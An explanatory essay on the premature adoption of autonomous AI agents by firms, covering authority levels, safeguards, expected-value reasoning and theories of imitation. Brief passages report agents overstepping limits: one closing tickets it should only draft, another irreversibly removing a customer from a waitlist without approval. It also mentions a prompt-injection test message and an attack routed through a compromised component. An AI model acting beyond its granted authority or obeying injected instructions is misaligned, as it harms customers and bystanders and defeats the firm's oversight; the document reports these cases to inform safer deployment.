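# Imitation among firms and the premature adoption of autonomous AI agents

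## What it means to adopt agents too early

An AI agent is a software system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions in other systems, with little or no human approval of each step. Firms use agents to write code, answer customers, handle IT requests and move information between business systems. Agents need permission to do this work, and firms can decide how much to give. Adoption is premature when a firm gives an agent more permission than it should, given how well the firm can currently limit, check and undo the agent's actions. One possible explanation for premature adoption is that firms copy others they see handing work to agents. There are competing hypotheses, and testing this one requires first defining "too early".

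### Agents, chatbots and scripts

In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, found no consensus on what defines an agent, but it identified common features. Agents generally plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The developer connects the model to tools, which are functions that look up a record, send an email or make a payment. The model reads the request and selects a tool, and the software runs the tool and returns the result to the model. The software repeats this loop until the model produces a final answer or a stopping rule applies, such as a maximum number of steps.

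Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived with a cracked base and asks for a refund. A simple chatbot can explain the returns policy but can't act on the order. A script, the older kind of automation, can pay refunds, but only by rules written in advance. It might pay if the order is under 30 days old and the warehouse has scanned the returned parcel, and otherwise send the case to a clerk. An agent can read the complaint, look up the order, check the customer's earlier claims, work out whether the policy covers a cracked base, pay the refund and write back. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, because it involves judgment and exceptions that fixed rules handle badly. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* draws a similar distinction, saying that generative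 AI may describe what should be done, while an agent can attempt to do it.

Sellers use the word "agent" more loosely. The research firm Gartner (2025) estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors selling "agentic" products offered real agents, and used the term "agent washing" for renaming existing chatbots, assistants and scripts as agents. A firm that announces it has adopted agents may therefore not have given any software new power to act.

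### Authority as a matter of degree

An agent's authority is what it may do without a person's approval: which systems it can reach, and what it can change, spend or promise. The shop can give its refund agent a lot of authority or very little.

- The agent suggests. It reads the complaint and recommends a refund, and a clerk makes the payment.
- The agent acts with approval. It prepares the payment, which goes through once a clerk has agreed.
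- The agent acts alone up to a limit. It pays refunds under, say, $100 and sends larger ones to a clerk.
- The agent acts alone without a limit.

Graded scales like this are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for the remote control of undersea machines, which came before the familiar levels of driving automation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels based on the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

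Their main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A designer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. The shop can therefore buy the best model on the market and let it only make suggestions. This matters for timing because if better models automatically brought broader authority, there would be no decision to call premature.

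An agent's authority depends on what it can do as well as on whether someone must approve its actions. IMDA separates an agent's "action-space", the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, the degree to which it can decide how to act. An unsupervised refund agent can do little damage if it can only read order records, but a lot if it also has access to the payment system. Even an agent that cannot move money may commit the shop to a payment by telling a customer in writing that $900 is on its way.

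### Safeguards

Safeguards limit, check, stop and undo an agent's actions, and assign responsibility for them. The simplest is to limit access. The refund agent needs the order records and the refund tool, but not payroll. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario in which access is too loosely controlled. A firm uses an agent to sort support tickets and adds another company's scheduling component without thoroughly reviewing its access. The system checks permissions at start-up and then relies on the stored result. An attacker who takes over the scheduling component can use the agent to reach customer accounts, and then move on to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Tighter access and a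 new permission check on each request would have made this much harder.

Before launch, the shop tests the agent on awkward and hostile cases, such as a message telling it to ignore its instructions and pay the sender $1,000. After launch, the shop logs what the agent does and which tools it uses, so that somebody can work out how a bad payment happened. The Government of Canada advises keeping these logs in a system that the agent cannot alter.

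In OpenAI's tools for developers, the model can propose a sensitive action, such as cancelling a customer's order, and the run then pauses until a person approves or rejects it. But reviewers who face a constant stream of requests tire of them and come to trust the model's proposals, so the approval step can lose most of its value.

Staff need to be able to stop an agent and undo its actions when other safeguards fail. In one of the Canadian government's illustrative cases, a service agent that should only draft replies starts closing tickets during a surge in demand, because the ticketing system marks a case as resolved after certain kinds of reply. Staff who have a stop button and a tested way of reopening tickets can fix this quickly. Other actions are harder to reverse. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about an assistant that, while booking gym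 classes for its user, removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval and could not reverse the change. Similarly, a shop can correct a wrongly refused refund with an apology and a payment, but it may be unable to recover a refund it wrongly paid.

### When adoption is premature

Adoption is premature when a firm gives an agent authority even though narrower authority, or waiting for safeguards, would have had a higher expected value given what could be known at the time. Expected value is the gain minus the sum of the possible losses, each multiplied by its probability. In a shop, for example, broad authority could mean that the agent pays any refund alone, and narrow authority that a clerk approves the larger ones. A large loss might come from fraudsters who discover wording that gets false claims paid.

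| Choice | Monthly gain | Monthly chance of the loss | Size of the loss | Expected value per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad authority now | $100,000 | 8% | $2,000,000 | −$60,000 |
| Narrow authority now | $40,000 | 1% | $200,000 | +$38,000 |
| Broad authority with better safeguards | $100,000 | 1% | $2,000,000 | +$80,000 |
| Broad authority now, smaller loss | $100,000 | 8% | $500,000 | +$60,000 |

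Granting broad authority now would lose the shop an average of $60,000 a month (100,000 − 0.08 × 2,000,000 = −60,000), which is $98,000 worse than narrow authority. Once safeguards have cut the risk to 1%, broad authority becomes the best choice in the first three rows if the safeguards cost less than $42,000 a month. The shop should therefore start with narrow authority and broaden it later.

Only the size of the loss changes in the last row. Granting broad authority at once is now worth $22,000 a month more than granting narrow authority, so it is not premature, even though the safeguards are still unfinished. Better safeguards would raise the figure to $95,000, but the shop loses money by waiting for them. Missing safeguards therefore make adoption premature only when the losses they would prevent are large enough.

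The result also depends heavily on the probability of a loss, which is the number a firm is least likely to know. If the loss would be $2 million, broad authority beats narrow authority only when the monthly risk is below 3.1%. A shop with a few months of trial data could easily mistake 8% for 2%. The definition therefore refers to what a firm could have known at the time, so that ignorance doesn't excuse a firm that skipped an obvious test and no firm is blamed for something nobody could have foreseen.

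The calculation treats a $2 million loss as equal to twenty bad months, but a loss that size could put a small shop out of business, which strengthens the case for giving the agent narrow authority. The calculation also counts only the shop's own money. It leaves out people like the gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list and had no part in the decision to use an agent. A rollout can be well timed for the firm even if it harms other people.

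Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, the six agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and the containment of risk ahead of efficiency, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. However, the agencies are concerned with security and do not weigh a particular firm's gains against its losses. OpenAI, which sells agents, similarly advises that large refunds should trigger human oversight until confidence in the agent's reliability grows.

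A firm can adopt agents before most other firms do without adopting them too early. Dayos, an automation company whose case IMDA includes, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent after scoring each type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether human review was realistic. The agent resolves password resets and similar requests, about 60% of tickets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes, though Dayos says it will reconsider some of those as safeguards improve. Dayos is describing its own product, but the shop's figures support this way of dividing the work.

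Whether an adoption has failed depends on its results. Gartner predicted in June 2025 that firms would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Only the last of those reasons has much to do with giving agents authority too early. A firm that drops a refund agent after a year in which it only suggested refunds has wasted money, but it never gave the agent authority to issue them.

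Recklessness concerns how the firm decided. A reckless firm ignores a risk it knows about, or does not care to find out. A shop that never did the calculation, but whose largest possible loss happened to be $500,000, was reckless even though it did not adopt too early. A careful shop could still adopt too early if it misread its trial data.

A firm's results don't show whether it adopted agents too early. If the monthly risk is 8% and each month is independent, about 37 of every 100 shops with broad authority will get through a full year without the $2 million loss. Each will be $1.2 million better off and will look well managed. Meanwhile, about 11 of every 100 cautious shops will suffer their smaller loss. People find it hard to judge such cases fairly. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five studies in which students read descriptions of medical decisions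 and gambles, together with the results. Although the students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, they rated the thinking as better, or the decision maker as more competent, when the result was good. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication of the first experiment, found the effect again with 692 participants, compared with 20 in the original.

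Results are still evidence about the size of a risk. A loss in the first month is eight times as likely if the true risk is 8% as if it is 1%, and a run of losses across similar firms would be hard to attribute to chance. This evidence can inform the next decision, but showing that an earlier decision was premature requires showing what the firm could have known at the time.

### The argument in five premises

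The argument that imitation leads firms to adopt agents prematurely, and that failures then correct them, has five premises.

1. Firms copy adoption beyond what their own evidence supports. They might do so to look up to date, because they infer something from others' choices, or for fear of a rival. If each firm has good evidence of its own, a crowd of adopters needs no such explanation.
2. Firms copy the breadth of authority as well as the use of agents. A shop that copies only the use may end up with an agent that suggests refunds, which is a possible waste of money and not much of a danger.
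3. Safeguards spread more slowly than authority. If vendors supplied both together, even a firm that copied blindly would get the protection along with the power.
4. Failures follow from that gap. Agents also fail because the model is weak, the task is unsuitable or the running costs are too high, and failures of those kinds are no support for the argument.
5. Failures bring correction, meaning narrower authority, added safeguards, renegotiation, reversal or abandonment. Without it, premature authority could persist for as long as firms stayed lucky or kept their losses quiet.

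Evidence for one premise does little to support the others. In particular, copying and premature adoption can occur separately. A shop with $500,000 at stake might grant an agent broad authority only because a competitor did, and still be right to do so. A shop with $2 million at stake might wrongly make the same decision on its own because it misjudged the risk. Showing that imitation causes premature adoption requires cases in which a firm granted more authority than its own evidence justified, and would have granted less if other firms had not gone first.

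## Copying under uncertainty and the search for legitimacy

A firm might copy others' use of agents to look well run. Sociologists developed this explanation, called institutional theory, in the 1970s and 1980s, drawing heavily on studies of schools, hospitals and city governments. Its central concept is legitimacy, the belief of investors, customers, regulators and peers that a firm's management is proper and up to date. A firm seeking legitimacy may adopt a practice that does little for its work, because outsiders would think less of the firm without it.

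### Adopting what looks proper

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that modern organisations have so many departments, programmes and procedures partly because society regards them as the proper way to do things. The usual explanation was that these structures help to coordinate complicated work, but earlier research had often found only a loose connection between an organisation's formal structure and what its staff did all day. Staff broke rules, some decisions were never carried out, and inspections were too vague to control much. Meyer and Rowan called the shared beliefs about proper structure "myths" because people take them for granted without checking whether the structures improve the work, though a myth in this sense can still be true.

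Technologies can become myths too. According to Meyer and Rowan, accepted techniques make an organisation look "appropriate, rational, and modern" and protect it from accusations of negligence. Economic forecasting is one of their examples. Even if nobody in the firm reads or believes the forecasts, they reassure investors, and if the plan fails, managers can show that they made the decision rationally. An agent programme could protect a retailer's managers in the same way. If the agent pays thousands of false claims and the retailer loses money, the managers can still defend themselves by saying that they followed industry practice.

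Legitimacy also affects an organisation's finances. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations with prestigious or up-to-date structures get loans and investment more easily, and that those without the expected structures incur extra costs. A large employer that arranged no medical care for its workers, for example, could face higher insurance premiums and legal liabilities. They concluded that conforming improves an organisation's chances of survival whether or not it makes the work more efficient.

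Copying for legitimacy can therefore be sensible. If having an agent programme cuts a shop's borrowing costs by $10,000 a month, the shop should count that along with its savings on clerks. But it could probably get most of that benefit from an agent that only suggests refunds, since lenders rarely see what an agent has permission to do. The wish for legitimacy better explains why firms want agents than why they would give them broad authority, unless investors specifically reward claims that the agents work alone.

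The theory also fits some organisations better than others. Meyer and Rowan placed organisations on a continuum, from those whose success often depends on efficiency because customers can easily judge their output, to those such as schools, whose output is hard to judge and whose success depends more on conforming. A buyer can inspect a car and a court can find it defective, but a high school graduate is much harder to discredit. A refund agent's work is like the car, because wrong payments eventually turn up in the accounts. Market research that an agent writes for senior managers is harder to judge, so it is closer to a school's output.

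Concern for legitimacy can also make firms cautious. Meyer and Rowan thought that organisations lose legitimacy when they innovate in important structural ways, so a bank that let an agent make payments before anyone else did might have looked reckless. They cite safety departments and No Smoking signs as structures that protect organisations against charges of negligence. Firms could adopt safeguards for agents for the same reason, but these may not prevent harm, and firms can adopt them in name only, which sociologists call decoupling.

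### Coercive, mimetic and normative pressure

DiMaggio and Powell (1983) asked in *The Iron Cage Revisited* why organisations in the same field become so alike. They called the process isomorphism and identified three pressures behind it.

- Coercive pressure comes from governments and from organisations that a firm depends on, such as its parent company. A supplier feels it when its largest customer insists on placing orders through an agent.
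- Normative pressure comes from professions. Managers who took the same courses and belong to the same associations bring similar ideas to different firms. A head of IT might learn at a conference that competent IT departments now use agents.
- Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty. A firm that can't judge what to do models itself on similar firms that it thinks are more legitimate or successful. A retailer might give an agent control of refunds because a respected competitor has done so.

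DiMaggio and Powell expected organisations to copy one another when they understand a technology poorly, have ambiguous goals, or face an uncertain environment. Firms only partly understand agents. A shop cannot tell from an agent's design how it will handle an unusual complaint, and vendors use the word "agent" so loosely that the shop may not know what its competitor has bought. But firms can learn a lot from their own tests. Dayos, for example, could score the risks of its IT requests without knowing what anyone else had done. Testing helps least with rare losses, which may not occur during a short trial. Firms are therefore most likely to need other firms' experience when they decide how much authority they can safely give an agent.

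Whether the goals are ambiguous depends on who wants the agent. A support manager who wants customers to get refunds in one day instead of three can measure whether the agent achieves that. Copying is more likely when a chief executive tells every department to "put AI first", because that goal has no obvious measure and the departments may show progress by counting their agents or pointing to a competitor's.

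Most firms considering agents face uncertainty because products and prices change quickly and rules differ between countries. Li and Freeborn (2025), in *Reconfiguring Digital Accountability*, apply the three pressures to AI in accounting, where an international firm may have to satisfy the EU's detailed AI Act, looser British principles, data protection law and accounting standards together. Many of these rules require traceable records and a human who is accountable for the result, so coercive pressure in accounting may push firms towards safeguards even while competitors' example pushes them to adopt the technology. Li and Freeborn's argument is conceptual, so it does not establish which pressure is stronger.

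Even if all three conditions hold, they don't determine what firms will copy. Uncertainty is also a good reason to wait, and a firm can copy others that are waiting. If the most respected banks let agents only draft payments, a bank that imitates them will grant narrow authority. Mimetic pressure leads to broad authority only if admired firms have granted it, or if other firms believe they have. A press release about an "autonomous" agent could produce that belief even if clerks at the admired firm still approve every payment.

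### Early and late adopters

If organisations copy for legitimacy, their reasons for adopting a practice should change as it spreads. Tolbert and Zucker (1983), in *Institutional Sources of Change in the Formal Structure of Organizations*, tested this on civil service reform in US cities between 1880 and 1935. The reform replaced political patronage in city jobs with hiring and promotion on merit. It spread quickly where states required it and gradually where cities could choose. Among cities that could choose, characteristics such as size and the share of immigrants predicted which ones adopted early, but not which ones adopted later. Tolbert and Zucker concluded that the early cities were responding to their own problems, while the later ones adopted the reform because it had come to be expected of a proper city government.

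If shops followed the same pattern, 20% of those with many complaints might adopt a refund agent in the first year, compared with 4% of those with few. Three years later, 30% of the remaining shops in each group might adopt one. Shops with many complaints, which were five times as likely to adopt in the first year, would then be no more likely to adopt than shops with few.

To find out whether firms are adopting agents because their competitors have, researchers would need to know when each firm adopted them, how well its work suited them, and how many of its competitors had adopted by then. They would need to measure suitability before adoption, because a firm may reorganise its work around an agent and look well suited only afterwards. They would also need to set aside firms that adopted because a parent company or large customer required it, as Tolbert and Zucker did with cities under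 state mandates. To judge whether adoption was premature, they would also need to know what each agent could change or spend without approval and which safeguards the firm had at the time.

This pattern could still appear without any search for legitimacy. Agents might have become so cheap that even a shop with few complaints saves money by using one. The busy shops that still have not adopted agents after three years may be unusual, perhaps because their order systems are too old to connect to one, which would hold down adoption in the group that seems to need agents most. Later adopters may also have learned from earlier ones that agents work.

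Researchers could rule out some of these explanations by comparing similar shops that face the same prices but whose competitors adopted agents at different times for unrelated reasons. Suppose one shop's main competitor had a help-desk contract that expired in 2025, while a similar shop's competitor was tied to its contract until 2027. If the first shop adopts an agent sooner, falling prices can't explain the difference. Its competitor's decision probably influenced it, but the comparison would not show whether the shop wanted to look modern, learned something useful or feared losing customers.

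A firm that adopts late in Tolbert and Zucker's sense may still adopt before agents are safe to use, because "late" describes its place among adopters and safeguards may develop more slowly than adoption spreads. If most shops adopt refund agents within three years but reliable fraud checks take five, shops that adopt in the third year will still lack those checks. If the checks take only two years, shops that copy others in the third year will start with protection that the first adopters lacked.

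### Copying the crowd, the leader or the result

Haunschild and Miner (1997), in *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, distinguished three kinds of copying.

- In frequency imitation, a firm copies what is common. An insurer lets an agent settle small claims because most other insurers do.
- In trait imitation, a firm copies organisations with certain features, such as size or success. A small online shop lets an agent pay refunds alone because the largest retailer in the country does.
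- In outcome imitation, a firm copies what seems to have worked. A software company lets an agent install updates after a competitor reports that its own agent halved the time this takes.

They tested the distinction on 539 corporate acquisitions between 1988 and 1993, looking at which investment bank each buyer chose as its adviser. They measured outcomes by the premiums buyers had paid in a bank's earlier deals, meaning the amount above the target company's market value. All three kinds of copying occurred independently of one another, but buyers took account of earlier premiums only when those premiums were very striking. *Corporations Learn from Each Other* (1997), a plain-language account of the study from Stanford Graduate School of Business, reports that buyers still chose some banks with a record of high premiums, which Haunschild attributed to those banks being well known and successful.

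When it was hard to value the target or judge the banker's skill, buyers relied more on how many other firms had used a bank and relatively less on the premiums, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. This is some reason to expect firms to adopt agents because many others have, since the results of agents are harder to compare. Researchers and competitors can look up the price of an acquisition, but a firm with an agent can publish the hours it saved and leave out the refunds it paid by mistake. Still, choosing an adviser for one deal differs from giving software continuing access to a payment system, so the study can't show how strong the effect would be for agents.

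Each kind of copying can mislead. A practice may be common only because firms copied one another. A good result at one competitor may be luck. Results from many firms would be much more informative, provided the firms with losses reported them too.

Copying a large or admired firm is probably most misleading when a firm is deciding how much authority to grant an agent. The large retailer may have a fraud team that keeps the monthly risk at 1%, while the small shop has no such team and faces an 8% risk. In the earlier example, that difference determined whether broad authority made or lost money. The shop can see that the retailer's agent pays refunds on its own, but it can't easily see the fraud team. The retailer might also survive a $2 million loss that would bankrupt the shop. *How Much to Copy?* says that research on organisational learning commonly assumes, often without stating it,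 that copying high performers helps the copier. For the refund agent, that assumption holds only if the shop can copy the safeguards too.

### What the evidence can establish

Critics object that researchers often infer a search for legitimacy from the absence of an economic motive. Tolbert and Zucker found that local characteristics no longer predicted which cities adopted civil service reform, and concluded that cities had begun adopting it to gain legitimacy. But they did not measure how much approval a city gained from reform, and any need they failed to measure could have produced the same result.

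A wave of agent adoption could happen without any copying, for economic reasons. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) models a firm that replaces an employee with an AI agent when this lowers its costs after allowing for risk. Part of the agent's cost is the cost of training the AI system, divided by the number of places that use it. If training costs $10 million, each of 10 deployments must cover $1 million, but each of 1,000 must cover only $10,000. If the developer passes on the saving, every new adopter makes adoption cheaper for the rest. Firms would then adopt in quick succession even if none of them cared what the others thought. The model describes what a cost-minimising firm should do and leaves out behavioural and political influences, so it does not show that firms actually decide this way. Still, a cluster of adoptions is poor evidence of imitation,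 because falling costs could also produce one.

Institutional researchers have answered this objection in two ways. Some test legitimacy against an explicit economic model. *Intra- and Inter-organizational Imitative Behavior* examines how Japanese firms entered foreign markets, which economists explain by the costs of making and enforcing contracts. Adding measures of all three kinds of imitation explained the firms' choices significantly better than those costs alone, and later entrants tended to follow the pattern set by earlier ones. But the later entrants may have copied earlier choices because they provided useful information about the market, rather than to gain approval.

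Other researchers measure legitimacy directly. In *Does Isomorphism Legitimate?*, Deephouse (1996) measured the legitimacy of commercial banks using regulators' assessments and the tone of media coverage. Banks whose strategies were closer to the industry norm had greater legitimacy, even after Deephouse accounted for their age, size and performance. Staw and Epstein, and later Wang, used measures of corporate reputation to study the rewards for adopting fashionable techniques. This work is good evidence that conformity can bring approval, but weaker evidence that managers conform in order to get it, since a bank might follow the norm for other reasons and gain approval as a side effect.

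Mimetic pressure is also difficult to separate from normative pressure. Suppose a retailer hires a head of IT from a competitor, and the new manager introduces the kind of agent that the competitor uses. The retailer may be copying the competitor, or the manager may be applying what the profession now considers good practice. DiMaggio and Powell acknowledged that their three types are not always distinct in practice. Researchers can sometimes trace how a practice spreads. For example, studies of company boards have examined whether firms that share directors adopt the same defences against takeovers. But a shared director can pass on professional opinion as easily as news of what another firm did.

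The distinction affects how firms would respond to new professional guidance. If firms give agents broad authority because their IT managers' profession approves of it, a change in that profession's guidance could narrow agents' authority across the industry. If they are copying one admired retailer, the guidance may have little effect until the retailer changes its policy.

Surveying managers about the pressures they feel does not fully avoid these problems, because researchers must still decide which answers count as which pressure. *Predicting Intention to Adopt Interorganizational Linkages* (Teo, Wei and Benbasat, 2003) surveyed chief executives, finance chiefs and heads of IT about financial electronic data interchange, a system for exchanging payments and payment information between firms' computers. Coercive, mimetic and normative pressure all predicted whether a firm intended to adopt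 it. The study treated adoption by competitors as mimetic pressure and adoption by suppliers and customers as normative pressure. But adoption by suppliers and customers also makes the system more useful, because a firm needs partners to exchange payments with, so that measure may partly reflect an ordinary economic benefit.

The survey also measured what managers believed and intended. A manager who already wants the system may pay more attention to competitors that have it, so wanting to adopt could create the sense of pressure. Managers may not know their own motives, or may prefer to describe copying as strategy. Asking three executives in each firm reduces the influence of any one person's impressions, but all three may share the same story about why the firm needs the system. Beliefs are still worth measuring because they are part of the process that institutional theory describes.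 A manager who wrongly thinks that every competitor has an agent may copy them anyway. To show that the belief caused the decision, researchers would have to change some managers' beliefs about their competitors by giving them new information, then compare their decisions with those of managers who received none.

*Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of this research, points out that many empirical studies treated isomorphism as the cause of a practice's spread, whereas DiMaggio and Powell had described it as a possible result. Two retailers with identical refund agents may have copied each other, or they may have bought the same product and kept its default settings, much as firms that installed the same business software in the 1990s came to work in similar ways. A researcher could tell which happened by checking whether the retailers chose the agent's spending limit themselves,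 and what they knew about each other when they chose it.

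## Copying as inference and as rivalry

A firm that does not care about appearances may still copy others, because it can learn about a technology from their choices or because their choices affect its profits. Economists have modelled both motives, and in these models the result can be bad for all firms even though each one reasons correctly.

### How a cascade starts

An informational cascade is a run of decisions in which each firm rationally ignores its own evidence and follows the firms before it. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that it takes little to start one. *A simple model of herd behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) independently reached a similar result.

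Suppose similar shops decide one after another whether to let an AI agent pay refunds on its own. This is equally likely to be a good or a bad idea for all of them, and the gain from a right choice equals the loss from a wrong one. Each shop runs a private trial, which points to the right answer with probability p > 1/2. Each can see what earlier shops chose, but not how their trials went. A shop whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

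The first shop follows the result of its trial, so the second shop can infer that result from the first shop's choice. If the first shop adopted and the second shop's own trial also went well, the second shop adopts. If its own trial went badly, the two results cancel out and it tosses a coin.

Suppose both shops have adopted and the third shop's trial goes badly. The third shop has to estimate how likely two adoptions would be in each case.

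- If the idea is good, the first trial must go well (p), and the second must either go well too (p) or go badly and leave the coin to land on adoption ((1 − p)/2). The probability is p(p + 1)/2, which is 0.595 when p is 0.7.
- If the idea is bad, the first trial must mislead (1 − p), and the second must either mislead too (1 − p) or be right and leave the coin to land on adoption (p/2). The probability is (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, or 0.195.

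Two adoptions therefore raise the chance that the idea is good from 50% to 75% (0.595 out of 0.79). The third shop's bad trial lowers it to 57%, still more than half, so the shop adopts. The third shop would have adopted whatever the result of its trial, so the fourth shop learns nothing from that choice and faces the same problem. Every later shop adopts too. Two refusals start a cascade of refusals in the same way.

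If one of the first two shops adopts and the other refuses, their choices cancel out and the third shop is in the same position as the first. The probability of such a split is p(1 − p), or 0.21. The chance that no cascade has started after ten shops, which requires five split pairs in a row, is 0.21 to the fifth power, or about 0.04%.

| Accuracy of each trial (p) | Correct cascade after two shops | Wrong cascade after two shops | No cascade yet | Share of cascades that are wrong |
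|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.480 | 0.280 | 0.240 | 37% |
| 0.7 | 0.595 | 0.195 | 0.210 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.720 | 0.120 | 0.160 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 0.855 | 0.055 | 0.090 | 6% |

With p at 0.7, a cascade leads to the right choice about 75% of the time, while a single shop relying on its own trial would be right 70% of the time. If 101 shops pooled their trial results and went with the majority, they would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The herd does much worse than this because most of the trial results never affect anybody's choice.

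A shop in a wrong cascade has copied beyond what its own evidence supports, but given what it knew, adopting had the higher expected value. Its adoption was premature only if it could easily have learned more first, perhaps by running a longer trial or asking the first two shops what their trials had shown.

In the model, wrong cascades of refusal are as likely as wrong cascades of adoption when gains and losses are equal, so it doesn't predict that firms will adopt too much. Iowa farmers interviewed about hybrid corn had waited an average of nine years between hearing of it and planting it, and Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest this delay may have been a cascade of refusals. If the possible loss is somewhat larger than the possible gain, balanced evidence is a reason to refuse. A single refusal then starts a cascade, while a cascade of adoption still needs at least two good trials. Because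 agents can cause large losses, firms that copy only to learn from others' choices should often be too cautious about adopting them.

Something else would have to bias the errors towards adoption. One possibility is that refusals are harder to see. A shop that launches an agent may announce it, but a shop that tries one and decides against it has little reason to tell anyone. An observer who fails to allow for the missing refusals would see five announcements and conclude that every shop that tried an agent adopted it.

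A well-informed leader can also make the herd worse off. If the first shop's trial is right 71% of the time and everyone else's is right 70% of the time, the second shop copies the first even when its own trial disagrees. Every later shop does the same, so all of them are right 71% of the time. If the first shop's trial is right only 69% of the time, a second shop whose trial disagrees follows its own result. The choices that later shops see then reflect more trials, and the herd settles on the right answer about 80% of the time. Copying an admired retailer that knows only slightly more than its competitors could therefore make the industry worse off, even though copying is the best choice for each shop.

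### Why cascades are fragile

A weak public warning can break a cascade of a thousand adoptions as easily as a cascade of three, because only the first two adoptions carried any information. In the example with p at 0.7, suppose a regulator publishes an unfavourable report on refund agents, and such reports are right 57% of the time. The report is much less reliable than any one shop's trial, but combined with a bad trial it just brings the chance that agents are a good idea below half. Shops with bad trials now refuse, but those with good trials still adopt, so adoption doesn't stop at once. Because choices again depend on trials, later shops can learn from earlier shops' choices.

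Repeated public information makes a correct cascade more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated that when p is 0.75 and nothing is published, shops late in the sequence are in the correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public signal per thousand decisions raises this to 86%, and ten per thousand raise it to 98%.

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested whether people behave as the model assumes. Participants had to guess which of two urns the experimenters were using. Two thirds of the balls in each urn matched that urn, so a single draw indicated the right urn two thirds of the time. Participants took turns privately seeing one ball and announcing a guess to the others, earning money if they were correct. In 56 rounds of the main design, earlier guesses favored one urn strongly enough to make following them rational, and cascades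 formed in 41 of those rounds. Some of these cascades settled on the wrong urn.

The participants were students who knew the exact composition of the urns, whereas a shop doesn't know how accurate its own trial is, let alone its competitors'. But *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which finance professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade also followed others' mistaken choices against their own signals.

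### Copying to protect a reputation

The shops in a cascade want to make the right choice, but a manager may want to look competent, which can call for a different choice. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who worry about their reputation in the labour market may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial evidence of their own, because they get less blame for a mistake that other managers also made.

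Their explanation assumes that able managers' signals are correlated, so able managers tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose half of all heads of IT are able. The able ones judge an agent correctly 90% of the time, and they always reach the same verdict because they rely on the same good evidence. The others' judgments are no better than coin tosses. Observers see what two heads of IT chose and how the agent turned out, and they assume each choice reflects what that manager believed.

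If both managers adopt and the agent fails, observers should give the second manager a 33% chance of being able, because two able managers could both have been misled. If the first refuses, the second adopts alone and the agent fails, the chance is 7%. Able managers never disagree in this example, so at least one of the two must be a coin-tosser, and it is probably the one who was wrong. If able managers made their mistakes independently, the chance would be 17% in both cases, and adopting together would not protect the second manager's reputation.

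The second manager can also gain by refusing alone and being right. On these figures, though, that gain is small enough that a manager who cares only about reputation should still follow the first one's adoption whenever the agent has more than about a 31% chance of working.

Scharfstein and Stein thought that reputational herding required this correlation. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that in Scharfstein and Stein's model, herding requires the correlation only in the special case where a manager's evidence reveals nothing about the manager's own ability. In the symmetric version of the model, that case arises only if everyone initially thinks success and failure are exactly equally likely.

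Suppose instead that everyone starts by giving an agent a 60% chance of working, managers' evidence is right 70% of the time on average, and their errors are independent. The first manager gets good evidence and adopts, and the second gets bad evidence. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so the chance is still 60%. Adopting is therefore more likely to look right, and the second manager adopts. But if success would earn the firm $100,000 and failure would cost it $200,000, adopting loses an average of $20,000.

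This firm's adoption was premature because its manager had enough information to see that refusing had the higher expected value. Observers reward the manager for being right and give too little weight to the cost of being wrong. Giving a refund agent broad authority can lead to the same mistake. If that authority carries an 8% monthly risk of losing $2 million, a manager who grants it will look right in 92% of months.

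Able managers probably have correlated evidence about agents, because many agents run on the same few language models and managers who follow the field closely read the same test results. This correlation makes it safer for a manager to fail when others fail too. It also makes other firms' choices less informative, since ten adoptions by firms that all relied on one vendor's demonstration provide little more evidence than one.

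Concern for their reputation can also make managers cautious, because a manager who grants AI agents more authority than others do risks failing alone. The theory predicts that managers will grant about as much authority as they believe others have granted.

### Telling inference from rivalry

Lieberman and Asaba (2006), in *Why do firms imitate each other?*, sorted theories of imitation into two groups. In information-based theories, firms follow others they think are better informed. In rivalry-based theories, they copy competitors to keep up with them or to limit the rivalry between them. A shop is drawing an inference if it adopts an AI agent to handle refunds because a competitor's adoption suggests that the product works. It is responding to rivalry if it already knows how well the product works but adopts it because customers are leaving for a competitor that pays refunds in a minute.

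Balzano and Giachetti (2026), in *Revisiting speed of imitation from a competitive dynamics perspective*, define imitation more narrowly, as a deliberate response to an identifiable rival in the same industry. They would use the term "diffusion" for a shop's decision to follow a general trend. The explanation of premature adoption depends on whether the shop would have chosen differently if others had not adopted, even if it had no particular competitor in mind.

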